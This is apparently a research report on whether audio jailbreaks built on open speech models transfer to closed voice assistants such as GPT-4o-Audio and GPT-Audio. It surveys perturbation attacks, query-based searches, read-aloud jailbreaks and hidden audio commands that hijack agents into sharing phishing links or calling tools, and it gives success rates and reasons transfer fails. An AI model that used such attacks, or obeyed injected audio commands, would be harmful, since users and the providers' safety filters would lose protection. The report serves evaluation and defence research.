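# What weak audio jailbreak transfer does and does not show about the safety of closed voice assistants

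## What is a transfer test, and what could its failure mean?

Voice assistants such as ChatGPT's voice mode and Google's Gemini answer spoken questions with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, sometimes audio, that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

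Researchers build most audio jailbreaks on open models, whose weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The models behind the best-known assistants are closed, so outsiders can only send them sound and collect the reply. Researchers therefore often run a transfer test, in which they tune a recording on an open model and then play it to a closed one. Quite often the closed model refuses as usual. Whether that is good news depends on what the test can detect, and judging this takes some knowledge of how these systems turn sound into an answer.

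### From sound to answer

In the older design, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, a text-only language model answers the transcript, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way before a later version replaced them with one, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. This design is still common, which *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers in speech models, attributes to its modularity, since it works with existing text models. However, the transcript does not preserve tone, pace or background noise.

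A speech-native model takes audio in directly. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, divide it into three parts. An acoustic encoder converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a short slice of sound. A connecting layer maps those vectors into the numerical space in which the language model represents words, usually shortening the sequence on the way. The language model then continues from them much as it would from text. *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) puts the chain in one line:

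$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{L}\left(\left[\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{E}(x));\, \mathbf{E}_{\text{text}}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the sound, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder, $\mathcal{C}$ the connecting layer, $\mathcal{L}$ the language model and $\hat{y}$ its output. $\mathbf{E}_{\text{text}}$ stands for written instructions that accompany the audio.

In many such models, every link in this chain is smooth arithmetic, so anyone who holds the weights can calculate the gradient, which is how a tiny change at any point in the recording would shift the output. A perturbation is a change to the audio signal computed to alter the model's behaviour, and it need not change any word a human listener hears. Some models make the gradient harder to calculate. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates continuous models, which pass the encoder's vectors along unchanged, from discrete models, which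 first replace each slice of sound with an entry from a fixed vocabulary. The replacement breaks the gradient, and the paper's attack reached discrete models only through audio built using continuous ones.

Models that take in sound directly also differ less from systems that transcribe first than the diagram suggests. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) paired open models that take in sound directly with transcribe-first systems built on the same language model and compared their answers question by question. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its transcribe-first counterpart (0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, agreed less with its counterpart, with kappa values between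 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks for which a transcript suffices. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash fell between the two, though Billa had to compare it with a system built on a different language model. It is therefore hard to know from outside how much the sound beyond the words affects a closed model's answer.

### The test, step by step

Any test of an attack assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. People outside the company that owns a closed model have only black-box access.

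That leaves two main routes. A query-based attack searches by sending many inputs to the target itself and reading the replies. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, did this with spoken requests, resending each one in randomly altered versions, up to 7,200 times, until a version obtained a forbidden answer. Such searches can be expensive, and providers can cap the number of queries, as Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, an early study from Amazon, point out. A transfer attack does the searching elsewhere:

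1. The researchers choose a surrogate, an open model on which to build the attack. Peri and colleagues note that transfer works best when surrogate and target share an architecture, and the architecture of a closed target is usually a matter of guesswork.
2. They compute a perturbation on the surrogate. Starting from a recording $x$, they look for a change $\delta$ that brings the surrogate's reply $M(x+\delta)$ close to a reply $y$ of the attacker's choosing; in symbols, they minimise a loss $L(M(x+\delta),\, y)$ that measures the gap. A recording that fails even on its own surrogate is no use for the next step.
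3. They play the finished recording, unchanged, to the target. "Play" may mean uploading a file through the API, the interface through which other programs reach the model, or it may mean a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.
4. A judge marks each reply as forbidden or not. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a model whose verdicts people check.

The result is an attack success rate. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, define it for $n$ harmful requests as

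$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left(\tilde{x}_i,\, M(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered version of request $i$, and $E$ is 1 if the judge finds the model's reply unsafe and 0 if not. The formula hides a choice about counting. Hughes and colleagues count a request as broken if any of its many tries succeeds. Suppose someone sends 100 requests ten times each, and 20 of them succeed exactly once: that is 20 percent of requests and 2 percent of tries, and both figures are honest. The permitted number of tries is part of the attack budget, along with computing power and money. Feng and colleagues complain that studies differ so much in budgets, threat models and judges that nobody can compare their rates directly.

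### Three things that "safe" can mean

If the rate is zero, the narrowest conclusion is that the target resists this attack, meaning these recordings, made with these surrogates and scored by this judge. A much stronger claim is that the target resists any attacker within a stated threat model, including one who learns of the failure and tries something else. A single failed attack cannot establish that, because the claim also covers attacks nobody has built yet.

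Chen and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-Audio show that the result of a transfer test depends heavily on the threat model. When the attacker controlled the whole recording and wanted harmful instructions, none of the transferred audio worked. Some of it did work when the attacker could only add sound after an innocent user's question and wanted the assistant to give that user an abusive refusal, which is a much less demanding goal.

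Most people care about a third claim, that the deployed assistant is safe to use. A voice assistant combines a model with system-level safeguards outside it, such as filters, monitors and account rules. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for that model, describes protections at both levels. A test can easily cover one level and miss the other. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter in Google's Gemini service, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same, so their Gemini results are for the model without that filter. ChatGPT's current voice model also passes harder questions to another OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety training that counts for such work is that of the model doing it, so testing the voice model alone would miss this part of the product. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also offered GPT-Live-1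 to outside developers, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced, so one closed model may now be used in assistants with quite different protections.

A paid service doesn't always run on a closed model, either. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports successful transfer to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. For two of them, the researchers had a local model from the same family to build on, and the third shared its audio encoder with one of those local models. This is useful evidence that transfer can work when the surrogate is closely related to the target, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

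An assistant can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses many harmless requests. One that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Across ten open models, Feng and colleagues found that a cautionary instruction cut the average attack success rate from 24.5 to 6.4 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1 to 46.1 percent.

### Why a recording may do nothing to its target

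The target may be robust. Its developer may have trained it on enough spoken attacks, or enough varied speech, that the perturbation has no effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training, together with filtering of inputs and outputs, is the likely reason the attack failed on GPT-4o-Audio, though they could not check this. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of attack, which varies the tone of voice instead of computing a perturbation. It found GPT-4o less vulnerable than an open model, though not immune.

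Alternatively, the attack may be too specific to its surrogate. A perturbation exploits the exact numbers inside one encoder and one language model, and those numbers differ in other models. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations built on seven other open models succeeded on between 0 and 4 percent of requests when played to Qwen2-Audio, even by the more generous of their two measures. Perturbations built on Qwen2-Audio itself succeeded on 90 percent. They guess that its private training data set it apart from the others. The poor transfer to Qwen2-Audio did not show that it was robust. Whether a closed model could be in the same position depends partly on the geometry of different models' weak spots.

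A transfer test may also fail because the audio changes on its way to the model. Chen and colleagues built audio to follow a user's question, but when it was played across a room it had no effect, even on the model they had built it for, until they accounted for the room's echo when constructing it. Peri and colleagues deliberately added random noise to incoming speech as a defence, and it drowned out much of the perturbation. A service that compresses or cleans up speech before the model receives it might do the same by accident. Recordings can also be too long. When Chen and colleagues turned written jailbreaks into speech, many failed on speech-native models partly because one widely used encoder accepts at most 30 seconds of audio. These failures have little to do with safety training. Distortion does not always favour the defender, though. In a passage of the GPT-4o System Card reproduced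 by ConductAtlas, a database of platform disclosures, OpenAI mentions anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, background noise and echo made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

An attack may also fail to transfer because a filter blocked it before it reached the model, or because the model gave an unsafe answer and the filter caught it. Someone outside sees a refusal either way. When Chen and colleagues ran Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, over exchanges from their whole-recording attack, it flagged 99.9 percent of the unsafe ones (along with about three quarters of the safe ones). A very vulnerable model behind such a filter would look robust. The same classifier caught none of the abusive refusals that the attacker had provoked by adding sound after a user's question.

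The last possibility is that the attack worked and the test missed it. Peri and colleagues found that speech models often mishear a question and give an irrelevant answer, which is hard to classify as either a refusal or a success. Automatic judges make mistakes in both directions. Hughes and colleagues had people read every reply their classifier flagged, because false alarms accumulate over thousands of tries. Replies also vary between runs. When Hughes and colleagues repeated an input that had already worked, it succeeded only about one time in five, so a test that played it once would usually record a failure. Small tests can also miss attacks that rarely succeed. If an attack succeeds on 2 percent of requests, a test with 50 independent requests has a 36 percent chance of finding no success.

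These explanations can be true at the same time. A moderately robust model behind a filter, attacked with ill-suited audio over a lossy connection, would produce the same zero success rate as a model that nobody could break.

### Robust models or immature attacks

One view is that failed transfer is a sign of robustness. The best argument for it is that transfer is a realistic attack. Attackers without access to the weights must either search for an attack on the target itself or bring one they built elsewhere, and if the attacks they bring keep failing, the target has passed a somewhat relevant test. The companies behind closed models also have commercial reasons to invest in safety training and filtering.

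The other position is that the failure shows only how immature the attacks are. Peri and colleagues believed in 2024 that theirs was the first study of jailbreaks on unified speech and language models, so the field is young. Chen and colleagues leave better transfer to future work and name techniques from older research that they had not tried. Hughes and colleagues report many audio experiments that failed before and alongside the method that worked. Luo and colleagues, surveying the wider literature, find that attacks are mature and defences underdeveloped. Their view fits neither position well, but it concerns published research, not what companies do in private.

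Much of the disagreement is about how often such a recording would fail against a model that is in fact vulnerable. If a robust model always withstands it and a vulnerable model withstands it half the time, one failure doubles the odds that the target is robust. If a vulnerable model instead withstands it 98 times in 100, one failure raises those odds by about 2 percent, and further failures add little when the recordings all come from the same surrogate. The Qwen2-Audio result is close to that second figure, but it covers only one model and one method, and a closed model may be more or less similar to the available surrogates than Qwen2-Audio was.

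## How weak is the transfer to closed voice models?

In tests, attacks transferred to closed voice models in anywhere from none to about half of the cases tried. Most of that variation comes from the attacker's goal and the attack method. Chen and colleagues found no transfer in their 2025 tests on GPT-4o-Audio, which are also the closest match to what most people mean by an audio jailbreak.

### Zero and 34 percent on the same model

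Chen and colleagues used eight open speech models as surrogates and gave GPT-4o-Audio two kinds of recording. For the first kind, they had a synthetic voice read 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list used in many jailbreak studies, and computed a perturbation meant to make the model comply. Each recording of the second kind was one of 50 harmless everyday questions to a voice assistant, followed by audio meant to elicit a fixed abusive refusal.

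None of the harmful requests worked, whichever surrogate produced the perturbation. The fixed phrase worked on 13 to 34 percent of questions, depending on the surrogate.

Those percentages depend on how one counts. Chen and colleagues sent each recording ten times. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if try $j$ of recording $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. With $N$ recordings, their two measures are

$$R_{\text{tries}} = \frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij} > 0\right]$$

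The 13 to 34 percent is $R_{\text{any}}$, the share of recordings that succeed at least once in ten tries. $R_{\text{tries}}$ is the share of all tries that succeed. In one test of transfer between open models, the same recordings scored 57.5 percent on $R_{\text{any}}$ and 17.3 percent on $R_{\text{tries}}$.

For GPT-4o-Audio, the paper's discussion of the result gives only $R_{\text{any}}$. If every question were equally easy to hijack and the tries were independent, 13 and 34 percent would correspond to about 1.4 and 4.1 percent of tries. The true share is probably higher, since some questions are likely to be easier than others, but it could still be small. Which measure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone asking for harmful instructions can ask nine more times, so $R_{\text{any}}$ is a fair measure of what they could get. $R_{\text{tries}}$ is the better guide for an attacker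 who plays a sound after another person's question, because they usually have one chance.

This problem doesn't affect the zero result, since no successes means zero on both measures. But the test used only 50 requests, so a surrogate with a true success rate of 6 percent would still score zero about one time in twenty. Running eight surrogates helps less than it seems to, because all eight used the same 50 requests.

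Chen and colleagues saw the same gap, though smaller, on the open models, where they had full access to the weights, and they suggest two reasons why the fixed phrase is easier to produce. The phrase is short, whereas a harmful answer has to stay coherent and on topic for many sentences. Safety training also covers requests for dangerous instructions heavily, but developers have had little reason to train a model against giving an odd refusal to a question about the weather. The scoring differs too. A classifier judged whether the harmful answers were actually harmful, while the fixed phrase only had to appear at the start of the reply. So I would read the 34 percent as a measure of how well an outsider can control the model's words, not of how well its refusals hold up.

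### What the spoken instruction contributed

A more basic problem with the fixed-phrase result is that the added audio contained speech telling the model to disregard what it had heard and give the phrase. GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have followed that instruction, with the perturbation contributing little or nothing.

The obvious control is to play the same speech without the perturbation, after the same questions, ten times each. If that produced the phrase on 20 percent of questions, the perturbation would explain little of the result. The written results give no such rate for GPT-4o-Audio, only one example, in which a user asks how many stars the solar system has. The model ignored the plain spoken instruction and answered correctly, then gave the abusive phrase when the perturbed version followed the question. But if even the perturbed audio fails on most tries, one failure of the plain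 speech would be expected even if the perturbation had no effect. Elsewhere the paper mentions that some unperturbed audio succeeded, without naming the model.

The definition of $N$ may include a partial control. Chen and colleagues leave out inputs that succeed "without attacks". For harmful requests, this clearly means requests that the model answers when simply asked. For the fixed phrase, it could mean the user's question alone, which would exclude nothing, or the question followed by the unperturbed instruction, which would be the missing control. Thirteen percent of 50 questions is 6.5, so perhaps some questions were left out, but the figure could equally be loosely rounded.

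Two other pieces of evidence in the paper bear on this, though neither settles it:

- On the open model Qwen-Audio, audio containing the same kind of spoken instruction scored zero when it crossed a room and the perturbation had not been built to survive the echo. The instruction alone evidently did not move Qwen-Audio. However, Qwen-Audio was designed for analysing recordings and not for conversation, and a model designed to do what a voice asks might well behave differently.
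- All eight surrogates used the same spoken instruction, so if the instruction did all the work, the eight rates should differ only by chance. They differ by 21 points. With 50 independent questions each and a true rate of about 23 percent, though, chance alone would typically put 17 points between the highest and the lowest of eight.

Chen and colleagues could have run a cleaner test. They had also built versions of the attack on music, background sounds and harmless speech, none of which contained instructions for the model, and these worked nearly every time on the models they were built for. But they sent GPT-4o-Audio only the version with the spoken instruction. If music had made it produce the phrase, the perturbation would have been the only plausible cause.

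Without a control, the result supports the fairly modest claim that sound added by a bystander could sometimes take over GPT-4o-Audio's reply. The maker of a smart speaker should care about that weakness whether the words or the perturbation caused it. But the result is weak evidence that computed perturbations transfer to a closed model, because the perturbation could account for anything from none of the 34 percent to all of it.

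### Jailbreaks read aloud

In an earlier test, perturbations also transferred poorly. Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's speech-to-speech API. One of their methods optimised audio on the open model SpeechGPT and then played it to GPT-4o, and they describe its success rate as low. SpeechGPT was their only surrogate for this method, and it may have been a poor one. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, whose attack is called AudioHijack, found SpeechGPT much the hardest of 13 open models to attack, even with access to its weights. The likely reason, according to that paper, is that SpeechGPT reduces all sound to a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio units, which gives an attacker few options.

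Kang and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no perturbation, in which a synthetic voice reads out written jailbreaks tuned on text-only language models. On harmful requests in eleven categories, one of these jailbreak methods succeeded 47 percent of the time, as judged by a language model. The rate was 50 percent under a cruder test that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

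As a control, Kang and colleagues also spoke the same requests without a jailbreak, and GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 8 percent of them, as judged by the language model. Most of the 47 percent is therefore due to the jailbreak. That figure is an average across categories, which ranged from 13 percent for illegal activity to 83 percent for economic harm and for adult content. It also depends on the requests chosen, since the read-aloud jailbreaks did poorly on GPT-4o in a separate comparison in the same paper.

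The near-perfect success rate on GPT-4o that people cite from *AdvWave* comes from a query-based attack, which involves no transfer. A language model repeatedly rewrote each request using GPT-4o's replies, with fewer than 30 queries per request, and a synthetic voice read out each version. The language model judged 99 percent of the requests successful.

### Cases that work through meaning

The highest transfer rates to a model that is certainly closed come from *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026). The attack pairs a typed question, which must look harmless by itself, with a clip of speech or a sound effect that supplies the context that makes the question harmful. The audio is not tuned to a particular model's parameters. The attack depends on the target understanding the clip and combining it with the question.

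He and colleagues trained a language model to propose a case, read feedback on the target's answer and revise the case, for up to 30 rounds. They ran it on 520 AdvBench objectives against three open models (Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio) and OpenAI's closed GPT-Audio. A case counted as a success only if the typed question passed a safety check, the target could correctly report what was in the clip, and its answer was unsafe and drew on the clip. The second condition is useful because it keeps mishearing from being mistaken for safe or unsafe behavior.

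They then replayed the successful cases from each model on the others, with no further revision:

| Cases found on | Success when replayed on GPT-Audio |
|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 52.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 50.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 41.0% |

Searching directly on GPT-Audio succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, so much but far from all of the success rate is lost in transfer. Replayed cases succeeded 37 to 68 percent of the time between the open models, and the transfer rate to GPT-Audio falls within that range. The search was also no harder on GPT-Audio, where it took an average of 11.4 rounds, compared with 9.1 to 12.5 on the open models.

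He and colleagues got the 50 percent figure by replaying only cases that had already succeeded on a source model. If the rates are shares of those cases, as the description suggests, about 29 to 44 percent of the original 520 objectives ended in a successful transfer, depending on the source model. The replayed cases also came from a long search, since the first attempt on the open models succeeded only 23 to 30 percent of the time.

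He and colleagues compare their method with two existing collections of audio jailbreaks, which succeeded 24.6 and 11.3 percent of the time on GPT-Audio. These rates understate how well ready-made attacks do on the closed model, because many cases failed when their typed question didn't pass the safety check, which had nothing to do with GPT-Audio. Among the cases that passed, the rates work out at roughly 36 and 45 percent, not far below the rate for the replayed cases.

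I would not apply any of these numbers directly to a voice assistant. The cases need a typed question alongside the audio, and Chen and colleagues point out that smart speakers and in-car systems often accept only speech. He and colleagues used only Llama-Guard-3 to judge the final answers. That classifier wrongly flagged most of the safe replies in Chen and colleagues' tests, though He and colleagues gave it stricter instructions about what to count. They also report no rate for GPT-Audio when someone simply speaks the 520 requests aloud.

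Even so, a measured attack success rate of 50 percent would have to be badly inflated for the true rate to be zero. The difference from Chen and colleagues' harmful-request result much more likely comes from the kind of attack. A perturbation has to exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights, whereas a misleading combination of question and sound has to fool a model that understands both, and being good at understanding audio may even make a model easier to fool this way. Kang and colleagues' read-aloud jailbreaks are consistent with this explanation. The same method succeeded 47 percent of the time on GPT-4o but 0.1 percent of the time on SpeechGPT, a much weaker model.

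OpenAI's models also changed between the two tests, so some of the difference could be due to the models rather than the attacks. None of these papers tested both kinds of attack on the same closed model with the same requests and judge, which would be the way to find out.

### Commercial agents with published weights

The most impressive rates for computed perturbations come from AudioHijack, published in April 2026. The attacker is a third party who can alter a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that a user later gives to an assistant. The aim is to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The researchers tried six behaviours, including claiming not to hear anything, passing on a phishing link and using a software tool without permission. None of these is a harmful request in this report's sense, so the rates measure hijacking, and in most cases the attack had no refusal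 training to overcome.

For each behaviour, the researchers picked 50 attempts that had worked on a model running on their own machines and sent the audio to a commercial service. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal service showed the intended behaviour in 53 to 98 percent of trials, depending on the behaviour, and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini service in 52 to 97 percent.

The researchers had built this audio on the published weights of the same models, so the test was close to a white-box attack delivered through an API. But the audio still worked through the API, even though the researchers did not know exactly how the services formatted their instructions for using tools. The hijacked tool calls worked in 58 percent of trials on Phi-4-Multimodal and 65 percent on Voxtral-Mini.

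The audio was built on Voxtral-Mini, and the only different model it was tested on was Mistral's larger Voxtral-Small. The two have the same audio encoder, but Voxtral-Small's language model has 24 billion parameters and Voxtral-Mini's has 3 billion. Success rates fell to between 14 and 65 percent on Voxtral-Small. Averaged over the six behaviours, the audio succeeded about 72 percent of the time on the Voxtral-Mini service and 45 percent on Voxtral-Small.

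This is better evidence of a transferring perturbation than the fixed-phrase result on GPT-4o-Audio, because the method hides its command in ordinary recordings instead of using an audible instruction. The paper gives no rates for unaltered recordings on the commercial services, which matters more for some behaviours than others. An assistant might say that it can't help or can't hear even without an attack, and those two behaviours had the highest rates on Voxtral-Small. It would not produce the attacker's web address without an attack, and that behaviour had the lowest rate, 14 percent, down from 52 percent on Voxtral-Mini.

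Perturbations can still work on a different language model that uses the same encoder, but they are substantially less effective. Voxtral-Small isn't a clean example of a closed target, since Mistral launched Voxtral as an open-source family, but the attackers did not use its weights. The paper does not measure transfer to models whose encoder is also unknown, and it lists insufficient transfer across model families as a limitation.

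### The newest models, and the results side by side

None of these four papers tests GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime-2 (another recent OpenAI voice model) or a current Gemini voice model. The newest closed model they test is GPT-Audio, and the only perturbation results on a closed model are for GPT-4o, from 2024 and 2025. Those results are weak evidence about an assistant that now passes harder questions to a second model.

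The rates below count different things, so they show the range of results and can't be ranked.

| Attack | Target | Closed? | Success rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation built on SpeechGPT, harmful requests | GPT-4o speech API | Yes | Described as low | 2024 | Kang and colleagues |
| Written jailbreak read aloud | GPT-4o speech API | Yes | 47% of requests | 2024 | Kang and colleagues |
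| Perturbed harmful request | GPT-4o-Audio | Yes | 0% | 2025 | Chen and colleagues |
| Perturbed spoken instruction after a harmless question, to force a fixed phrase | GPT-4o-Audio | Yes | 13–34% of questions, at least once in ten tries | 2025 | Chen and colleagues |
| Hidden command built on the same model's weights | Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini services | No | 52–98% of trials | April 2026 | AudioHijack |
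| Hidden command built on a smaller model with the same encoder | Voxtral-Small service | No, but its weights were not used | 14–65% of trials | April 2026 | AudioHijack |
| Typed question plus audio clip, replayed from open models | GPT-Audio | Yes | 41–52% of replayed cases | August 2026 | He and colleagues |

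## Can a model be vulnerable even though no attack transfers to it?

Yes. A model is vulnerable if some input would make it break its rules, whether or not anyone has found that input. The zero transfer rate that Chen and colleagues got on GPT-4o-Audio therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe, because attacks built for one model may fail on another that is easy to attack in other ways.

A long run of failed transfers would still be decent evidence that there was little to find if models usually shared their weak spots. Images altered to fool one image classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks built on open language models have worked on closed ones, but image jailbreaks failed to transfer in a 2024 study of models that take in pictures. To explain the difference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an attack on the data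 itself can transfer, while an attack that exploits how one model happens to arrange its internal numbers usually can't.

### The rotation argument

The argument starts with a very simple model. It turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, which is its internal representation, and combines them using a fixed list of weights $w$ to get one output:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second model does the same calculation in a rotated coordinate system. If $Q$ is the rotation, the second model's representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{T}w$. The rotations cancel:

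$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

The two models give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell them apart just by sending inputs. Any change to the input therefore does the same harm to both.

If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to each model's internal representation, the first model's output moves by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These are equal only if the rotation $Q$ leaves the component of $\delta$ along $w$ unchanged.

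A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. In it, a higher output means that the model is more inclined to comply with a harmful request, $Q$ is a 90-degree rotation, and the attacker can make a change of length 1.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Representation of the request | (2, 5) | (5, −2) |
| Output with no attack | 2 | 2 |
| Output after adding (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
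| Output after adding (0, −1) | 2 | 3 |

The change (1, 0) is the best possible attack on the first model but has no effect on the second. The second model's own best attack, (0, −1), does just as much harm. If the second model were turned 180 degrees from the first instead, the change (1, 0) would lower its output to 1, making it a little safer.

I chose the 90-degree turn by hand, so it could be an unlucky case. Gupta and colleagues worked out what happens when $Q$ is random. The best attack of a given size points along $w$, and the share of its harm that carries over to the second model is

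$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The average of $R$ is zero, because the transferred attack is as likely to help the target as to harm it. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, the length of the internal lists in several of the language models they tested, this comes to about 1.2 percent. They bound the probability that $|R|$ reaches $t$ by $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$, so at this length the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

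The weak transfer doesn't depend on how vulnerable the second model is. Its own best attack does as much harm as the first model's, whatever the rotation. If the second model were ten times less sensitive, the transferred harm would typically be 0.12 percent of the original instead of 1.2 percent, and a tester counting refusals would see no effect in either case. In this situation, a failed transfer test provides almost no evidence about whether the second model is robust.

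### Tests on images and text

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, varying only the random seed. They then computed a single change that would make a classifier misclassify any picture from one class as another. When they applied the change to the pixels, it worked about as well, or slightly worse, on classifiers it hadn't been built for. When they applied it to the numbers inside the network, it worked on the classifiers it was built for and rarely on others. Attacks on the first layer sometimes carried over a little, perhaps because the networks have not diverged much by that point. Neither building the attack on as many as seven classifiers at once nor allowing a larger change made any apparent difference.

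That last result matters for audio because Chen and colleagues suggest building attacks on several surrogates at once to improve transfer. If audio perturbations behave like changes to a network's internals, using several surrogates may help less than they hope.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers inserted where a model would normally receive its representations of words, and which need not match any word that someone could type. They tuned soft prompts on AdvBench requests until one model complied, then tried them on other models whose word representations had the same length. In tests with eight models, the soft prompts almost never worked on a second one. I would not rely too heavily on this, because results varied a lot across five repeat runs even on the model the prompts were tuned for.

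A more convincing result comes from 13 closely related models, created as a deliberate exception by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model further on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, often with no loss. Average cosine similarity was used to compare how two models represent the same text. It is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated. Related models scored above 0.9 and separately developed ones below 0.05. Attacks transferred where the directions matched, as the rotation argument implies.

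A second measure of similarity, which rotation does not affect, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of separately developed models, even though their directions were nearly unrelated. Those pairs look quite like the textbook case, in which two models have much the same internal map rotated to different angles. However, the measure can also be high when a few large components dominate the numbers, so I would treat this as suggestive.

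They first showed that text attacks do transfer between models that accept images. They tuned a text string on two open models at a time and tried it on 14 others, where its success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent. It tended to do better on targets built around the same language model. The image jailbreaks from the earlier study had transferred little or not at all within the same family of models.

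They traced the difference to the connecting layer between the image encoder and the language model. Just after that layer, no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly. When they bypassed both components and directly altered the vectors that go into the language model, the attack transferred. An outsider who can only send a picture can't do that, so the experiment is useful for diagnosing the problem but isn't a practical attack.

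### From pictures to sound

Gupta and colleagues tested no speech models, so applying their results to audio is only an analogy. A recording is an input, so if two voice assistants computed exactly the same function from sound to reply, any recording that broke one would break the other, even if their internals were arranged differently. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly rearranging a model's weights might block attacks on its internals. That would not stop a recording if the rearranged model still gave the same replies.

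The analogy works if we treat the language model as what is being attacked and sound as an indirect way to change its internal numbers. In the notation from the first section, the surrogate's language model receives $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))$, and the attacker has chosen $\delta$ so that these vectors lead to harmful output. The target's language model receives $\mathcal{C}'(\mathcal{E}'(x+\delta))$, from an encoder and a connecting layer that a different company trained. Nothing steers these vectors toward any particular result. If their effect on the target is effectively random relative to the directions that matter, something like the 1 percent figure applies again.

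Ordinary speech is different because developers train every speech model to preserve the words. Two models may represent "unlock the door" with unrelated numbers and still both understand it. Spoken words therefore carry over between speech models in roughly the way that typed text does between language models. This fits the results in the last section, where read-aloud jailbreaks and misleading audio clips worked much better on closed models than perturbed harmful requests did.

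I see two reasons for caution:

- The experiments on pictures used models that attach a separately trained encoder to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest models instead learn from several kinds of data together. They suspect that image jailbreaks transfer poorly between such models for the same reason, but they did not test this.
- Some image attacks do transfer. The ones Gupta and colleagues list made meaningful changes to the picture, aimed for generally toxic output, or targeted one case instead of working on every request. They could not tell which of these features mattered. So the theory doesn't support a flat claim that perturbations never transfer.

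A direct test for speech would measure how similarly two models represent the same clips after the connecting layer, then check whether that similarity predicts transfer. The best audio evidence I have seen comes from experiments with a different purpose.

### The Qwen2-Audio case

Chen and colleagues used each of eight open speech models as a surrogate for building perturbed harmful requests. They played these requests to the other seven models and to two more open models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, that they could attack only by transfer. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates on each target across the surrogates.

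| Target | Share of tries | Share of requests, at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 10.0–36.7% | 33.3–100% |
| Qwen-Audio | 2.5–22.5% | 12.5–62.5% |
| Mini-Omni | 11.0–20.3% | 35.0–57.5% |
| BLSP | 23.1–53.9% | 23.1–53.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 2.2–22.6% | 4.4–47.8% |
| ICHIGO | 14.8–37.0% | 14.8–37.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 10.7–28.6% | 10.7–28.6% |
| SpeechGPT | 1.4–5.0% | 9.1–20.5% |
| LLaSM | 0.3–3.3% | 2.6–15.4% |
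| Qwen2-Audio | 0–1.8% | 0–4.0% |

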